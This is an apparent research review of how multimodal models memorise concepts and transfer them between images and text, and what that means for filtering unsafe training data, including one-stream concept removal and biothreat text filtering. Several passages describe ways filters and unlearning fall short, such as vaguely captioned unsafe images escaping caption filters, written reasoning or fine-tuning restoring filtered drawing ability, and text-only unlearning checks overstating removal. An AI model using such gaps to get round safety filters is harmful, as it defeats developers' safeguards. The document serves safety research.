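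Random changes to the captions reduced memorisation too. When Jayaraman and colleagues hid 30% of the caption tokens during training, the difference between the models fell from 9.1 to 3.4 points, while accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell from 25.2% to 24.1%. Hiding words makes it harder for a model to link a picture to its exact caption, but the model still learns what is in the pictures.

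#### Badly captioned pairs

A caption filter may also leave behind the kind of pairs that CLIP memorises most, those with incorrect or imprecise captions. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by comparing how well an image and its caption matched in a model trained on that pair and in one trained without it. In one experiment, they gave 500 of 5,000 test pairs incorrect or imprecise captions. The average memorisation score was 0.586 for those pairs and 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones.

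A caption filter is more likely to catch an unsafe image if its caption is accurate, so the remaining unsafe images should more often have vague or misleading captions. This suggests that the model would memorise a larger share of them, though Wang and colleagues did not study filtering or unsafe images. Stronger memorisation would not necessarily make the concept easier to use, because the model may link what it memorises to one odd caption that few users would ever type. Developers also have a reason unrelated to safety to remove these image-caption pairs, since the models performed better without them.

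*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the same research group's work to audio and video, and found that mismatches in meaning between modalities had the strongest influence on memorisation. The researchers also tried to reduce memorisation by adding random noise to the model's internal representations. In a model trained on sound, images and text, adding noise only to the sound reduced overall memorisation slightly, from 0.332 to 0.320, but memorisation between images and text rose from 0.222 to 0.235. Adding noise to all three reduced overall memorisation to 0.264 and lowered it for every pair of modalities. The differences are small, and adding noise is not the same as filtering data, but the results show that changing one modality can affect what a model retains through the others.

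#### A triangular badge

An example in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) shows directly that a generator can draw what its captions leave out, which none of these contrastive models can show. The researchers trained BAGEL, a unified model, to draw invented objects, including a badge belonging to someone called Lomarra. The training caption described the badge's wine-red enamel and gold border but not its triangular shape. BAGEL still drew a clearly triangular badge, so it must have learned the shape from the image.

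The name "Lomarra's badge" was enough for BAGEL to recover a visual property that the caption had left out, though it gave the wrong answer when asked about the badge's shape in text. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, and a badge's outline is much simpler than most unsafe concepts.

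## Does what a model learns from images become available in words, and the reverse?

What a model learns from images becomes only partly available in words, and the same is true in reverse. Transfer is usually weaker when the model has to draw a picture than when it only has to recognise one. In one experiment, three models learned 350 invented facts by drawing them. The best model drew 61% of them correctly but answered only 20% of written questions about them correctly, compared with about 16% for guessing. In another experiment, a model that learned to name people from pictures could then name about two-thirds of them from written descriptions.

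### Recognising a picture and drawing one

Cross-modal transfer occurs when a model uses something it learned in one modality, such as images, in another, such as text. Researchers measure it by teaching a model a fact in one modality and testing it in the other. "Learning from images" can refer to two different skills. A vision-language model learns to name a stranger from a picture, while an image generator learns to draw the stranger's face from the name. Recognising someone requires only enough detail to tell them from other people, while drawing them requires the model to specify everything in the picture, including eye colour and hairstyle, even if nobody ever asks about these details.

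In modal aphasia, a unified model can draw a thing correctly but cannot describe it. Unified models often recognise and draw with partly separate components. BAGEL, for example, has one branch for understanding and another for generation, and it encodes images in two ways. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that training on both understanding and generation helps more when a model receives and produces images in matching forms. Disrupting that match hardly affected models trained on one task, but it removed much of the benefit of training on both.

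### From drawing to words

Aerni and colleagues demonstrated modal aphasia in ChatGPT-5. In August 2025, they asked it to draw nine famous film posters from memory, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*, and to describe the same posters in writing in separate conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 compared the results with the real posters and wrote a checklist of details for each poster, which the researchers corrected by hand. The descriptions failed about 45% of the checklist items, compared with 6% for the drawings.

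ChatGPT-5's drawing of the poster for the second Harry Potter film met 16 of the 17 points on the checklist. But its description of the poster gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster.

The checklists somewhat exaggerate the error rate for descriptions. Whenever either version contained a major invention, the researchers added a point such as "Snape is not present". Nearly all of these inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were almost certain to fail those points. Without these points, the counts from one grading run give error rates of 35% for the descriptions and 5% for the drawings, which is still a sevenfold difference.

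The choice of model and posters also favoured drawing. Aerni and colleagues chose posters that ChatGPT-5 had memorised well, and left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two versions of Grok because those models could not reproduce any of the posters. OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT-5 produces images, so a partly separate system might do the drawing. The researchers think ChatGPT-5 represents text and images jointly, because it can edit a picture accurately over several messages, but they could not check this.

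The gap may come from the training data, because a web page is more likely to pair a film's title with its poster than with a detailed description of the poster. Telling ChatGPT-5 to "visualise" the poster before describing it did not solve the problem, but at the time it could not generate an image while reasoning.

#### Invented faces and words

Because of the uncertainty about ChatGPT-5, the researchers also trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on invented material. They generated 600 portraits, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each person a random name. The models learned to draw the right portrait for each name. The researchers updated only the language part of each model, so each model stored what it learned in the same component that writes its answers.

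Both models drew the portraits accurately. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as what colour someone's eyes are, they were right only about a third as often, barely better than guessing (around 20%). Harmon was poor at answering written questions in general, but it did clearly better than chance when the question itself described the person, so poor reading alone does not explain the result.

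A second test checked whether the models had memorised whole pictures. Each of 840 images combined a shape, a position, a background colour and a background pattern, each with a made-up name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The models trained on 80% of the combinations and could draw most of the others, so they had learned to draw what each word referred to. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position about 97% of the time. But when the researchers asked it in writing which position a made-up word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On shapes it scored 23%, a little above the 14% expected from guessing.

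Janus-Pro had learned the word "triangle" before this training, but it failed to learn that "leamasifer" means "triangle". The result therefore applies most directly to code words and unfamiliar names, and less to concepts that often appear in a model's training data under their ordinary names. The models were also trained only to draw the new material, not to answer questions about it, which may be why they answered so badly.

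#### Practice at putting images into words

*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, from October 2026, tested whether practice would help. The researchers invented 50 facts in each of seven categories, including the number on a player's jersey, the shape of a badge and which of two countries is larger on a map. Each fact appeared in about 25 training images, with captions that named the person or object but did not state the fact. The researchers trained three unified models to draw these images and to answer 10,000 unrelated written questions, so that the models would be familiar with the question format.

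The researchers then gave new versions of the models extra training on half of the people and objects in each category, and tested them on the other half. "Written practice" consisted of questions with written answers. "Mixed practice" added examples in which the model generates a picture, describes it and then answers.

| Model | Correct drawings | Correct written answers | After written practice | After mixed practice | Mixed practice, drawing first |
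|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

The first two columns cover all 350 facts, and the last three cover only the half without practice questions. Random guessing among the possible answers would score 16.0%. Without practice, only SenseNova-U1 beat that, mainly because it named the larger country 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two could score below chance because the questions were open-ended, so a model could give an answer outside the expected range.

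The gap was largest for jersey numbers. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of them correctly but got none of the written questions about them right. The comparison slightly favors drawing, because the drawing test reused prompts from training while the written questions about these facts were new.

After written practice with examples about other badges and maps, SenseNova-U1's score for badge shapes rose from 20% to 68%, and its score for country sizes from 68% to 100%. The model had never been given the tested answers in words, and guessing cannot explain such high scores. It must have learned the facts from the images but needed the practice before it could express them in words. No amount of practice in this experiment helped with jersey numbers or book titles, on which all three models still scored zero when they answered directly.

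Mixed practice helped GLM-Omni most. Its score for badge shapes was 64%, compared with 12% after written practice alone, and its score for the arrangement of stripes on a flag rose from 0% to 40%. When the researchers kept the same examples but stopped training the model to produce their images, its average score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%.

The last column of the table gives the models' scores when they could draw a picture before answering. GLM-Omni's score for jersey numbers rose from zero to 36%, and SenseNova-U1's rose to 20%. For example, SenseNova-U1 answered without drawing that a player called Dulmark wore number 69. When it drew the jersey first, it read the correct number, 31, from its picture. Going directly from a name to a written fact is difficult for the models, but they can often draw the object and then recognise what is in the drawing. This supports Aerni and colleagues'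 suggestion that models may need to visualise things while they reason.

Models were also usually more likely to answer correctly about things they could draw. After mixed practice, SenseNova-U1 correctly answered 44% of questions about things it had drawn correctly and 8% of questions about the rest. This difference could mean that some categories are easier both to draw and to answer questions about. Of the model's 50 correct answers, 45 were about badge shapes or country sizes, which it was already good at drawing before the practice. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that drawing a particular badge well made its shape easier to describe.

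### From words to drawing

Facts that a model learns from text also transfer poorly to its drawings, unless it puts them into words first. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* tested this with ten invented people. One of them, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 40 written questions and answers about each person, and counted the training as successful only if the model answered every written test question correctly. Then they asked the model to draw one of the people, or that person's favourite fruit or flower.

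| Task | Blip3o | Qwen-Image | Janus-Pro | BAGEL | BAGEL with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the person, fruit or flower from the name | 20% | 13% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| Draw the person from their attributes | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 15% |

The rates are consistent with only 30 drawings per model in the first row and 20 in the second, so the differences between models could easily be chance. The improvement from written reasoning is much larger and corresponds to 19 correct drawings out of 30 instead of 3. BAGEL could first write that Kaelorix likes strawberries, which turned the task into an ordinary request for a picture of strawberries.

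Reasoning helped BAGEL much less when it had to identify a person from their attributes. Text-only models have the same difficulty, known as the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot name A when given B. The low scores in the second row therefore partly reflect this difficulty, and not only poor transfer between text and images.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* They altered existing facts, rather than teaching new ones, by editing parameters in the language part of a unified model. For example, they might edit a model so that it writes that apples are blue, then ask for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour. They tested 2,971 edits on three models with three methods. The edits worked in text for up to 92% of facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, depending on the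 model and method. In images, the best overall success rate was 18.5%.

Written reasoning raised the overall image score for every combination of model and editing method, but image scores stayed below text scores. Ovis-U1 gained the most, rising from 9.7% to 28.3% with one method. In that case, the edit succeeded on 72% of the original text prompts, and the new fact appeared in 54% of the model's written reasoning and 28% of its images. Part of the loss therefore occurred before the model generated an image. The edit often stopped working when the wording changed, which is a weakness of editing rather than of cross-modal transfer.

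The rest of the loss occurred between interpreting the prompt and drawing the image. All three models use a language model for the first step and a separate network for the second. In Ovis-U1, a fixed layer between them compresses the language model's output, and Gao and colleagues found that little of the edit reached the drawing network. Written reasoning made the change in that network's input about 8.6 times as large. BLIP3o-4B has no such layer, and its edits changed the language model's output much more, but most of its images still did not show the new fact. A model that has seen many red apples may need a strong signal before it draws a blue one. An invented person's favourite fruit does not compete with earlier training in this way, so the two experiments test somewhat different things.

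Results also varied with the kind of fact. When the models reasoned in writing, they did best on occupations, which they could show through uniforms and tools, and on the relative size of objects. They did badly on precise shapes and on who had created something, which a picture rarely shows.

### When images are the input

Transfer can be stronger when the model doesn't have to generate images. For *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and generated 100 realistic pictures and 100 written descriptions of each person for training. They trained Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, to name each person from either the pictures or the descriptions. Then they tested it on one new picture and one new description per person.

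In the version of the experiment with the clearest figures, the model also learned each person's favourite number. After training on pictures, it could name everyone from a new picture and between 62% and 68% of them from a description. After training on descriptions, it could name everyone from a new description but only 35% or 36% of them from a picture.

Some of the apparent transfer from descriptions to pictures may be educated guessing. Picking one of the 100 names at random would be right 1% of the time, but the researchers chose names to suit each person's sex and background, and there were 16 combinations of these. If the people were spread evenly across the combinations, a model that matched only sex and background could get about one name in six right.

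Larger models did not transfer a greater share of what they learned to the other modality. Wen and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger ones scored higher in both modalities, but for each point of accuracy gained in the taught modality, all three versions gained about the same amount in the untaught one. Using varied pictures or descriptions instead of repeating a single one also raised both scores without changing that rate. Prompts that told the model to recall what it had learned in the other modality made no significant difference.

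Training the model to caption additional pictures helped when the pictures and descriptions were of the same kind as the training material, but not when they were ordinary captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image dataset. A filter that leaves in many captioned pictures of closely related subjects may therefore leave the model better able to connect what it learns from images with what it learns from text.

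#### Recognising something and recalling a fact about it

A model may also combine a picture with a fact that it learned only in text. Wen and colleagues taught one model to name people from pictures and, separately, used text to teach it the favourite number that went with each name. It did each task correctly at least 99% of the time. When asked for the number from a new picture, it was right 65% of the time, though it had never seen pictures and numbers together. A model that had learned the names from descriptions was right only 11% of the time when given a description and 5% when given a picture.

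In a separate test, the researchers printed each person's number on the training pictures but taught the model only the names. When asked for the numbers, the model almost never gave the right one. But its prediction errors differed slightly depending on whether a picture carried the correct number or someone else's, and a test based on those errors distinguished the two cases with a score of about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The model had therefore retained some information about the numbers that direct questions did not reveal.

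Answering questions about real facts from images takes the same two steps. To say which country a glacier is in from a photograph, a model must recognise the glacier and then recall its location. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on questions like this. It counted only pictures whose subject the model had identified correctly, and compared the model's answers with answers to text-only questions that named the subject. For models built on an existing language model, the original language model answered the text-only questions.

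Eleven of the 14 models did worse from pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19%, compared with 30% for the language model it was built on. GPT-4o fell only from 77% to 73%, and the scores of two versions of Gemma 3 did not drop.

The LLaVA models seem to recognize a picture's subject too late to recall some facts about it. Language models look up many facts about a subject in their early layers, but these models identified the subject only in their middle layers. When Venhoff and colleagues copied early-layer outputs from the original language model into the LLaVA models, they recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied them to random positions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped many models (Pixtral-Large improved from 56% to 71%), probably because once a model has written the subject's name, it can look up the fact from the text.

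*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in seven older models, including GPT-4V. The tests used only facts that a model had learned and pictures that it could identify. The models answered 84.7% of questions correctly when the text named the subject, but 42.1% when only a picture showed it.

### Unlearning through the other modality

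Incomplete transfer also makes it harder to remove knowledge after training. Wen and colleagues tested this on the models that had learned to name people from either pictures or descriptions. Training directly against the correct names damaged the models too much, so the researchers retrained them on wrong names and measured how often the models still gave the original names.

Unlearning affected descriptions and pictures more evenly when it used the modality from which the model had first learned the names. In a model that had learned from descriptions, retraining on descriptions with wrong names reduced accuracy on descriptions and pictures by similar proportions. In a model that had learned from pictures, the same retraining affected mainly descriptions, and the model could still name most of the people it had recognised in pictures. Retraining on pictures affected both modalities about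 equally in the model that had learned from pictures, but had a much weaker effect on descriptions in the model that had learned from descriptions.

Developers may unlearn a concept using text because text is easier to collect and check, but a model that learned the concept mainly from images may still recognise it. Developers would rarely know which modality a model had learned a concept from, and it probably learned common concepts from both. Giving people new names is also a crude form of unlearning, since it may hide the old association instead of erasing it. Wen and colleagues did not test how quickly the original names came back with retraining.

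*Words Before Pixels* (2026) compared how well vision-language models had unlearned unsafe material on text-only and image-only versions of the same test examples. Unlearning was generally more effective on the text-only versions, so a developer who checked only those would overestimate how much the model had unlearned.

### Why the results differ

Aerni and colleagues found almost no transfer from images to words, while Wen and colleagues found quite a lot. The two findings are compatible because the models learned different tasks. Wen's models learned to produce a name from a picture and were tested on producing the same name from a description, so they had already been trained to give the right words. Aerni's models learned to produce a picture from a name and were tested on words they had never been trained to give for that name. A high score in Wen's experiment therefore does not mean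 that the model could describe a person from memory, let alone draw them.

Transfer between images and words also depends on the type of knowledge. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that training on understanding and generation together improved both in geometry, vector graphics and 3D tasks, where the two abilities use the same knowledge. A rule of geometry applies to many pictures and questions, but the number on an invented jersey is an isolated fact, so nothing else in the training data helps a model connect the drawn number with the written one.

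Earlier exposure probably explains why Gemma 3 lost nothing on real subjects in Venhoff's test but much more on Wen's invented people. Its pre-training data presumably included many real landmarks in both pictures and text, so it had already learned to connect their names with their appearance. The invented people appeared in only one modality, during brief fine-tuning. Filtering a concept from only the text or only the images may leave a model in a similar position, because it removes the examples that would connect the concept's name with its appearance.

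Most unsafe concepts fall somewhere between a rule of geometry and an invented fact such as a jersey number. Words for weapons, blood and nudity usually appear in many contexts in a model's training data, so the model may connect them with images more easily than these experiments suggest. An extremist group's little-known symbol, or a code word like the one in Aerni and colleagues' refusal experiment, is closer to an invented fact.

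### Two consequences for filtering

Weak transfer limits how much of a concept learned in one modality becomes available in the other. Suppose a developer removes every written description of an extremist symbol but misses pictures of it labeled with the group's name. The model may learn to draw the symbol when a user names the group, but it will probably be worse at describing it. If the developer instead removes the pictures and leaves the descriptions, the model may be able to describe the symbol but may often fail to draw it from the group's name alone.

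This protection is easy to weaken, often by accident. With written reasoning, BAGEL's success rate at drawing facts it had learned from text rose from 10% to 63%, and developers add reasoning to image generators to help them follow complicated prompts. Training on other badges was enough for SenseNova-U1 to describe badges it had only seen in images. A model that can draw a picture and then inspect it can sometimes answer questions it gets wrong when using only text.

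It is also hard to tell from the transfer rates how many attempts a user would need. In Wen's experiment, 35% means that the model could name about a third of the people, not that each request had a 35% chance of success. A user might get a fact that did transfer on the first attempt, but repeating a question may not help if the model never made the connection.

The second consequence is that a written test can miss a concept that a model still holds visually. A developer who had tried to filter out jersey numbers would have seen SenseNova-U1 score zero in writing, even though it could draw 88% of them. An image test can also miss what a model can state in text. BAGEL drew only 10% of the facts about invented people correctly, though it could state all of them in writing.

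The any-route test for a unified model therefore has to include written questions, requests for drawings and pictures to identify. It should also let the model reason in writing before it draws and, if the system allows it, draw before it answers. A low score when the model draws first does not show that the visual knowledge is gone, because a model that can draw may fail this test for reasons unrelated to filtering. SenseNova-U1, for example, gave the right jersey number only 20% of the time even when it drew first.

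All four main experiments fine-tuned already trained models on harmless, invented facts, usually for a short time. During pre-training, a common concept appears in far more contexts, including captions that mention it indirectly and pictures of related things. This gives the model many more chances to connect text and images, so the low transfer rates in these experiments may underestimate how much a real filter would let through.

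## What happens when a concept is removed from one training stream only?

The model usually cannot use the concept for the task that the filtered stream teaches, but it may keep some of that ability or relearn it unusually fast. In the closest controlled test so far, models that had learned to recognise a colour or shape but had never practised drawing it could not draw it. Knowledge of spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects partly carried over to drawing. Models that had only drawn a colour or shape could not name it in a picture, but they learned to do so faster than models that had never encountered it.

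*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, tested this by removing ordinary concepts from the pre-training data. This is closer to filtering than the experiments in the previous section were.

### Taking yellow out of the data

The researchers rendered about a million scenes, each with one to seven objects drawn from eight colours, eight shapes and three sizes. A vision-language model wrote a detailed caption and a brief one for each scene. Software wrote one to three questions per scene from the renderer's record of the objects, so the answers were always correct.

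In the drawing stream, the model reads a caption and learns to produce the picture. In the understanding stream, it receives the picture and learns to write the caption or answer a question. Because both streams contain pictures and words, the experiment is an imperfect substitute for filtering only text or only images. If yellow is removed from the drawing stream, the model still sees yellow objects alongside the word "yellow" in the understanding stream. A developer who discarded whole pairs containing yellow before dividing the data into streams would remove it from both.

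The researchers removed five kinds of concept, one concept at a time:

- colours, such as yellow and red
- shapes, such as spheres and cylinders
- spatial relations, such as front-left and behind-right
- the size "large"
- counts of four or more objects

The researchers removed a concept from the drawing stream by deleting every scene that contained it, and from the understanding stream by deleting every caption, question and answer that mentioned it. A picture of a yellow cube could presumably stay in the understanding stream with a question about how many objects it showed, much as an unsafe image can get past a caption filter.

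The researchers compared each model with a baseline trained with the concept in both streams and a control trained with it in neither. For each concept, they gave the models 100 drawing prompts, such as "A yellow triangle is on the front-right side of the image". A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the relevant property correctly. They also asked the models 100 questions whose correct answer was the removed concept.

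Even the control had some indirect exposure. All the models used SigLIP 2, a frozen image encoder already trained on other images and text, which almost certainly included yellow objects. Using the same encoder keeps the comparison fair, but the control does not show how a system with no exposure would perform.

### Which concepts carried over

| Removed concept | Drawing, after learning it only in the understanding stream | Recognition, after learning it only in the drawing stream |
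|---|---|---|
| Colour | Same as control | Same as control |
| Shape | Same as control | Same as control |
| Spatial relation | Better than control | About the same as control |
| Size | Better than control | About the same as control |
| Count | Better than control | Slightly better than control |

For colours and shapes, removing a concept from one stream worked as well as removing it from both, at least on these direct tests. A model could answer "yellow" when shown a yellow triangle but still fail to draw one.

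Relations, sizes and counts may carry over more easily because they mostly rearrange things the model can already draw. A model that has drawn three cubes needs no new colour or outline to draw four, but it does need to know what "four" means, which it can learn from the understanding stream. The transfer was only partial, and the example pictures include both failures and successes.

The small differences are uncertain. With 100 test items, two models that are each right about half the time can differ by as much as 14 percentage points by chance. The researchers also used only one random seed, so the slight benefit of drawing practice for counting could easily be noise. The failure for colours and shapes is more convincing because it occurred in both directions.

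Drawing a yellow cube first would probably not help a model that has never learned to answer "yellow", because it could not name the colour in its own picture either. By contrast, SenseNova-U1 could sometimes read jersey numbers from its own drawing because it had already learned to read digits. Drawing first can therefore help with facts made up of familiar parts, but probably not with a basic visual word that was removed from the understanding stream.

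### Faster relearning

The researchers then used a method close to the relearning test to check whether the models had kept any hidden knowledge of the colours and shapes. They fine-tuned each model and the control for 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept, testing them every 200 steps.

They summarised each pair of learning curves by the average gap in accuracy,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_k - c_k\right)$$

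where $a_k$ is the accuracy of the model with one-sided exposure at check $k$, $c_k$ is the accuracy of the control, and $K$ is the number of checks. If both models learn equally fast, $\Delta$ is zero.

Models that had already been trained to draw a colour or shape learned to recognise it much faster than the control. For red, yellow, cylinders and spheres, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.133 to 0.273, an average lead of 13 to 27 percentage points over the run. The average doesn't show whether the lead was small but steady, or large at first and gone by the end. These models' training loss also fell faster than the control's over the first 1,000 steps.

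In the other direction, learning to recognise a concept gave models little help in learning to draw it. Models that had learned to recognise red or yellow were no faster than the control at learning to draw that colour. Models that had learned to recognise a shape had a small advantage.

The researchers think that drawing forces a model to learn fine visual detail, which it can reuse for recognition once it learns which words to produce. Recognition requires less detail, so a model trained on it learns less that it can reuse for drawing. Familiarity with the word "yellow" cannot explain the difference between the two directions. A model that had drawn yellow objects knew the word from its prompts, but a model that had only recognised them also knew it, and this did not help it learn to draw them.

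Removing a concept from one stream can pass one of the report's tests and fail another. Removing yellow from the understanding stream passed the name test, because the model did no better than the control when asked about yellow directly. It failed the relearning test, because the model recovered the concept faster than the control. Removing yellow from the drawing stream passed both tests. The researchers did not run the relearning experiment on relations, sizes or counts, but these had already failed the weaker test for drawing, because some of the knowledge was available without retraining.

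### When a few examples remain

These removals were much cleaner than would be possible with a real filter. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* includes a less complete removal, using generated pictures of smartwatch screens that show the time, a battery level and a sunny, cloudy or rainy weather symbol. The researchers removed the weather from all captions in the understanding data and reduced it to 5% of the questions, but kept it in the drawing data. If they used their usual 60,000 questions, about 3,000 still mentioned the weather.

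Models trained only on the understanding data had trouble identifying the weather. Models also trained to generate images did much better, although they saw the same small number of weather questions. A similar experiment with battery levels gave a weaker result. Image generation training helped models with a SigLIP encoder substantially, but it helped those with an encoder designed to reconstruct images less.

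In the models that struggled, the language component received the information it needed to identify the weather symbol but had not learned to use it. A simple classifier trained on the image information that reached each model's language component identified the weather with 100% accuracy, even for models with no drawing practice. Drawing practice seems to have taught the language component which words match which symbols, and the few remaining questions may have been enough for it to learn to use that knowledge in its answers.

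This fits the relearning result, in which a small amount of new data quickly brought out what the models had learned from drawing. It is also closer to filtering that catches 90% or 95% of the examples. However, the experiment had no control in which the weather was also missing from the drawing data. The models with drawing practice had also trained on 60,000 more examples, so some of their advantage could have come simply from more training.

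### What plain text contributes

A concept can also enter a model through text alone. Researchers used to think that text contained little information about how things look. *Leveraging Visual Knowledge in Language Tasks* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) attributed this gap to reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers already know, such as that bananas are yellow.

Later work found that language models learn a good deal about appearances anyway. For *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), researchers had language models write programs that draw shapes, objects and scenes. A vision system trained on the resulting images performed well on natural photographs. This suggests another way around an image filter, since a model that cannot produce a picture of an object directly may still be able to write code that draws it, though probably more crudely.

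Han, Tong and colleagues (*Learning to See Before Seeing*, 2025) tested which kinds of text most help a model answer questions about images. They trained language models on text alone, attached an image encoder, and fine-tuned the combined models on images and questions. A small amount of text describing the visual world was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. In one set of models, 60% of the training text involved reasoning, such as code and mathematics. Raising the share of visual descriptions from 5% to 15% increased the average score on image questions from 31.9% to 32.7%, but raising it to 30% reduced the score to 31.6%.

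If individual concepts follow the same pattern, a model may still learn most of what it could from text about an object's appearance when a text filter misses a few descriptions of that object. But Han and colleagues varied all visual descriptions together, not those of a single object, and they did not study unsafe content.

Text seemed to help more with reasoning about images than with perceiving them. Training on more reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy image questions with all three image encoders. Perception depended more on the encoder and on later training with images. This loosely matches the experiment with coloured shapes, in which relations and counts carried over to drawing better than colours and outlines did.

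#### More text, better pictures

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also used real data to measure the effect of adding text. It kept image training at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of web text. As text was added, the models became steadily better at answering questions about images, and the images they generated matched the prompts more closely. Adding image-understanding data also improved image generation, but adding image-generation data had little effect on understanding or language. The same pattern appeared with three other ways of encoding images, including one that used raw pixels instead of a pre-trained encoder.

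Other evidence suggests that drawing can help understanding on real data too. In *Cross-Task Generalization*, adding 350,000 drawing examples to LLaVA's training improved six of eight benchmark scores. But those examples also added new images and captions, so the gains may not have come from drawing itself.

A unified model can learn to draw well from a small drawing stream if its other streams are large. Researchers at Meta and Oxford trained two models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each. One devoted 25% of its training to drawing and the other only 5%, with the difference going to text. The 5% model scored slightly higher (0.482 against 0.467) on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match prompts that combine objects and properties. Removing much of the drawing data does not necessarily make a model worse at following prompts, so developers can't rely on a smaller drawing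 stream alone to prevent unsafe pictures.

These gains do not prove that the models learned from text what particular things look like. In another experiment, the researchers replaced real text with strings of repeated letters, such as "aaa bbb", which contain no information about the visible world. The strings improved a measure of image generation more than ordinary web text did, so some of the benefit of text must come from how it affects training in general.

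A model may also answer questions in tests of image understanding correctly by guessing from what it knows pictures usually contain. Han and colleagues gave one model an extra round of training on image questions with the images withheld, before its normal training with images. Its average score rose from 38.6% to 39.6%, with the largest gain on questions that depend on general knowledge.

### From coloured shapes to unsafe concepts

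A developer might deliberately remove an unsafe concept from only one stream. For example, they might want a unified model to recognise nudity so that it can moderate uploads, but not to draw it. They could keep labelled nude images in the understanding stream and remove them from the drawing stream. The results for colours and shapes offer some support for this plan, since learning to recognise them did not enable the models to draw them and gave little or no head start in learning to do so.

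But a naked body is much more complicated than a yellow cube. A model can learn about skin, limbs and poses from harmless pictures in the drawing stream, then learn how they fit together from the understanding stream. The results for spatial relations suggest that knowledge of how things fit together can carry over between the streams. Violence may be even harder to remove this way, because it often consists of ordinary people and objects in a harmful arrangement. That would fit Friedrich and colleagues' finding that image filtering reduced nudity much more than violence, though their generator had no understanding stream, so the comparison is only an analogy.

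Removing a concept from only the understanding stream is riskier than removing it from only the drawing stream. If a model has learned to draw an extremist symbol, a few labelled examples in later training may teach it to recognise the symbol faster than they would teach a model that had never learned to draw it.

A real unsafe concept would also be harder to isolate, because web images lack the renderer's records that let the researchers find every yellow object. The researchers tested drawing only with prompts that stated the removed concept directly. A model that learned an unsafe concept from only one training stream might fail such a prompt but still draw the concept after reasoning in writing, as BAGEL did with facts it had learned only from text.

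Someone who can retrain a unified model could still supply the drawing examples that its developer removed, even if the model had no head start in learning the concept, since brief fine-tuning was enough to teach Stable Diffusion a Pokémon it had never seen.

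## Does filtering text keep dangerous technical knowledge out, even when the model can read images?

Filtering text can keep a good deal of dangerous technical knowledge out of a model that learns only from text, but nobody seems to have tested whether this still works once the model also learns from images. In the strongest experiment so far, filtering lowered a language model's score on a test of biothreat-related knowledge from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give, and the model resisted long attempts to retrain it. The same knowledge can also appear in scanned pages, screenshots and slides, which a filter that checks only text documents would miss.

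### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the others on versions that left out documents on certain kinds of dual-use biology, meaning research with both legitimate and dangerous applications.

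The filter first checks each document against a blocklist of about 6,000 technical terms, drawn from those a language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on the target topics, according to the *Deep Ignorance* blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the target topics. Because the classifier processes so few documents, building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which came to 8.4% of the main training data.

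The researchers' expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, but the same facts can appear in a lecture or an exam. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, all in plain text, and trained the classifier on those too.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with questions meant to be harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they made two harder versions. The first keeps 868 questions that at least one of three other models got wrong when shown only the options. The second has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the options together. Instead, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a completion. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

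Training had a main phase and a short final phase with more instructional and specialist text. The researchers tried both filters in both phases.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
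| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

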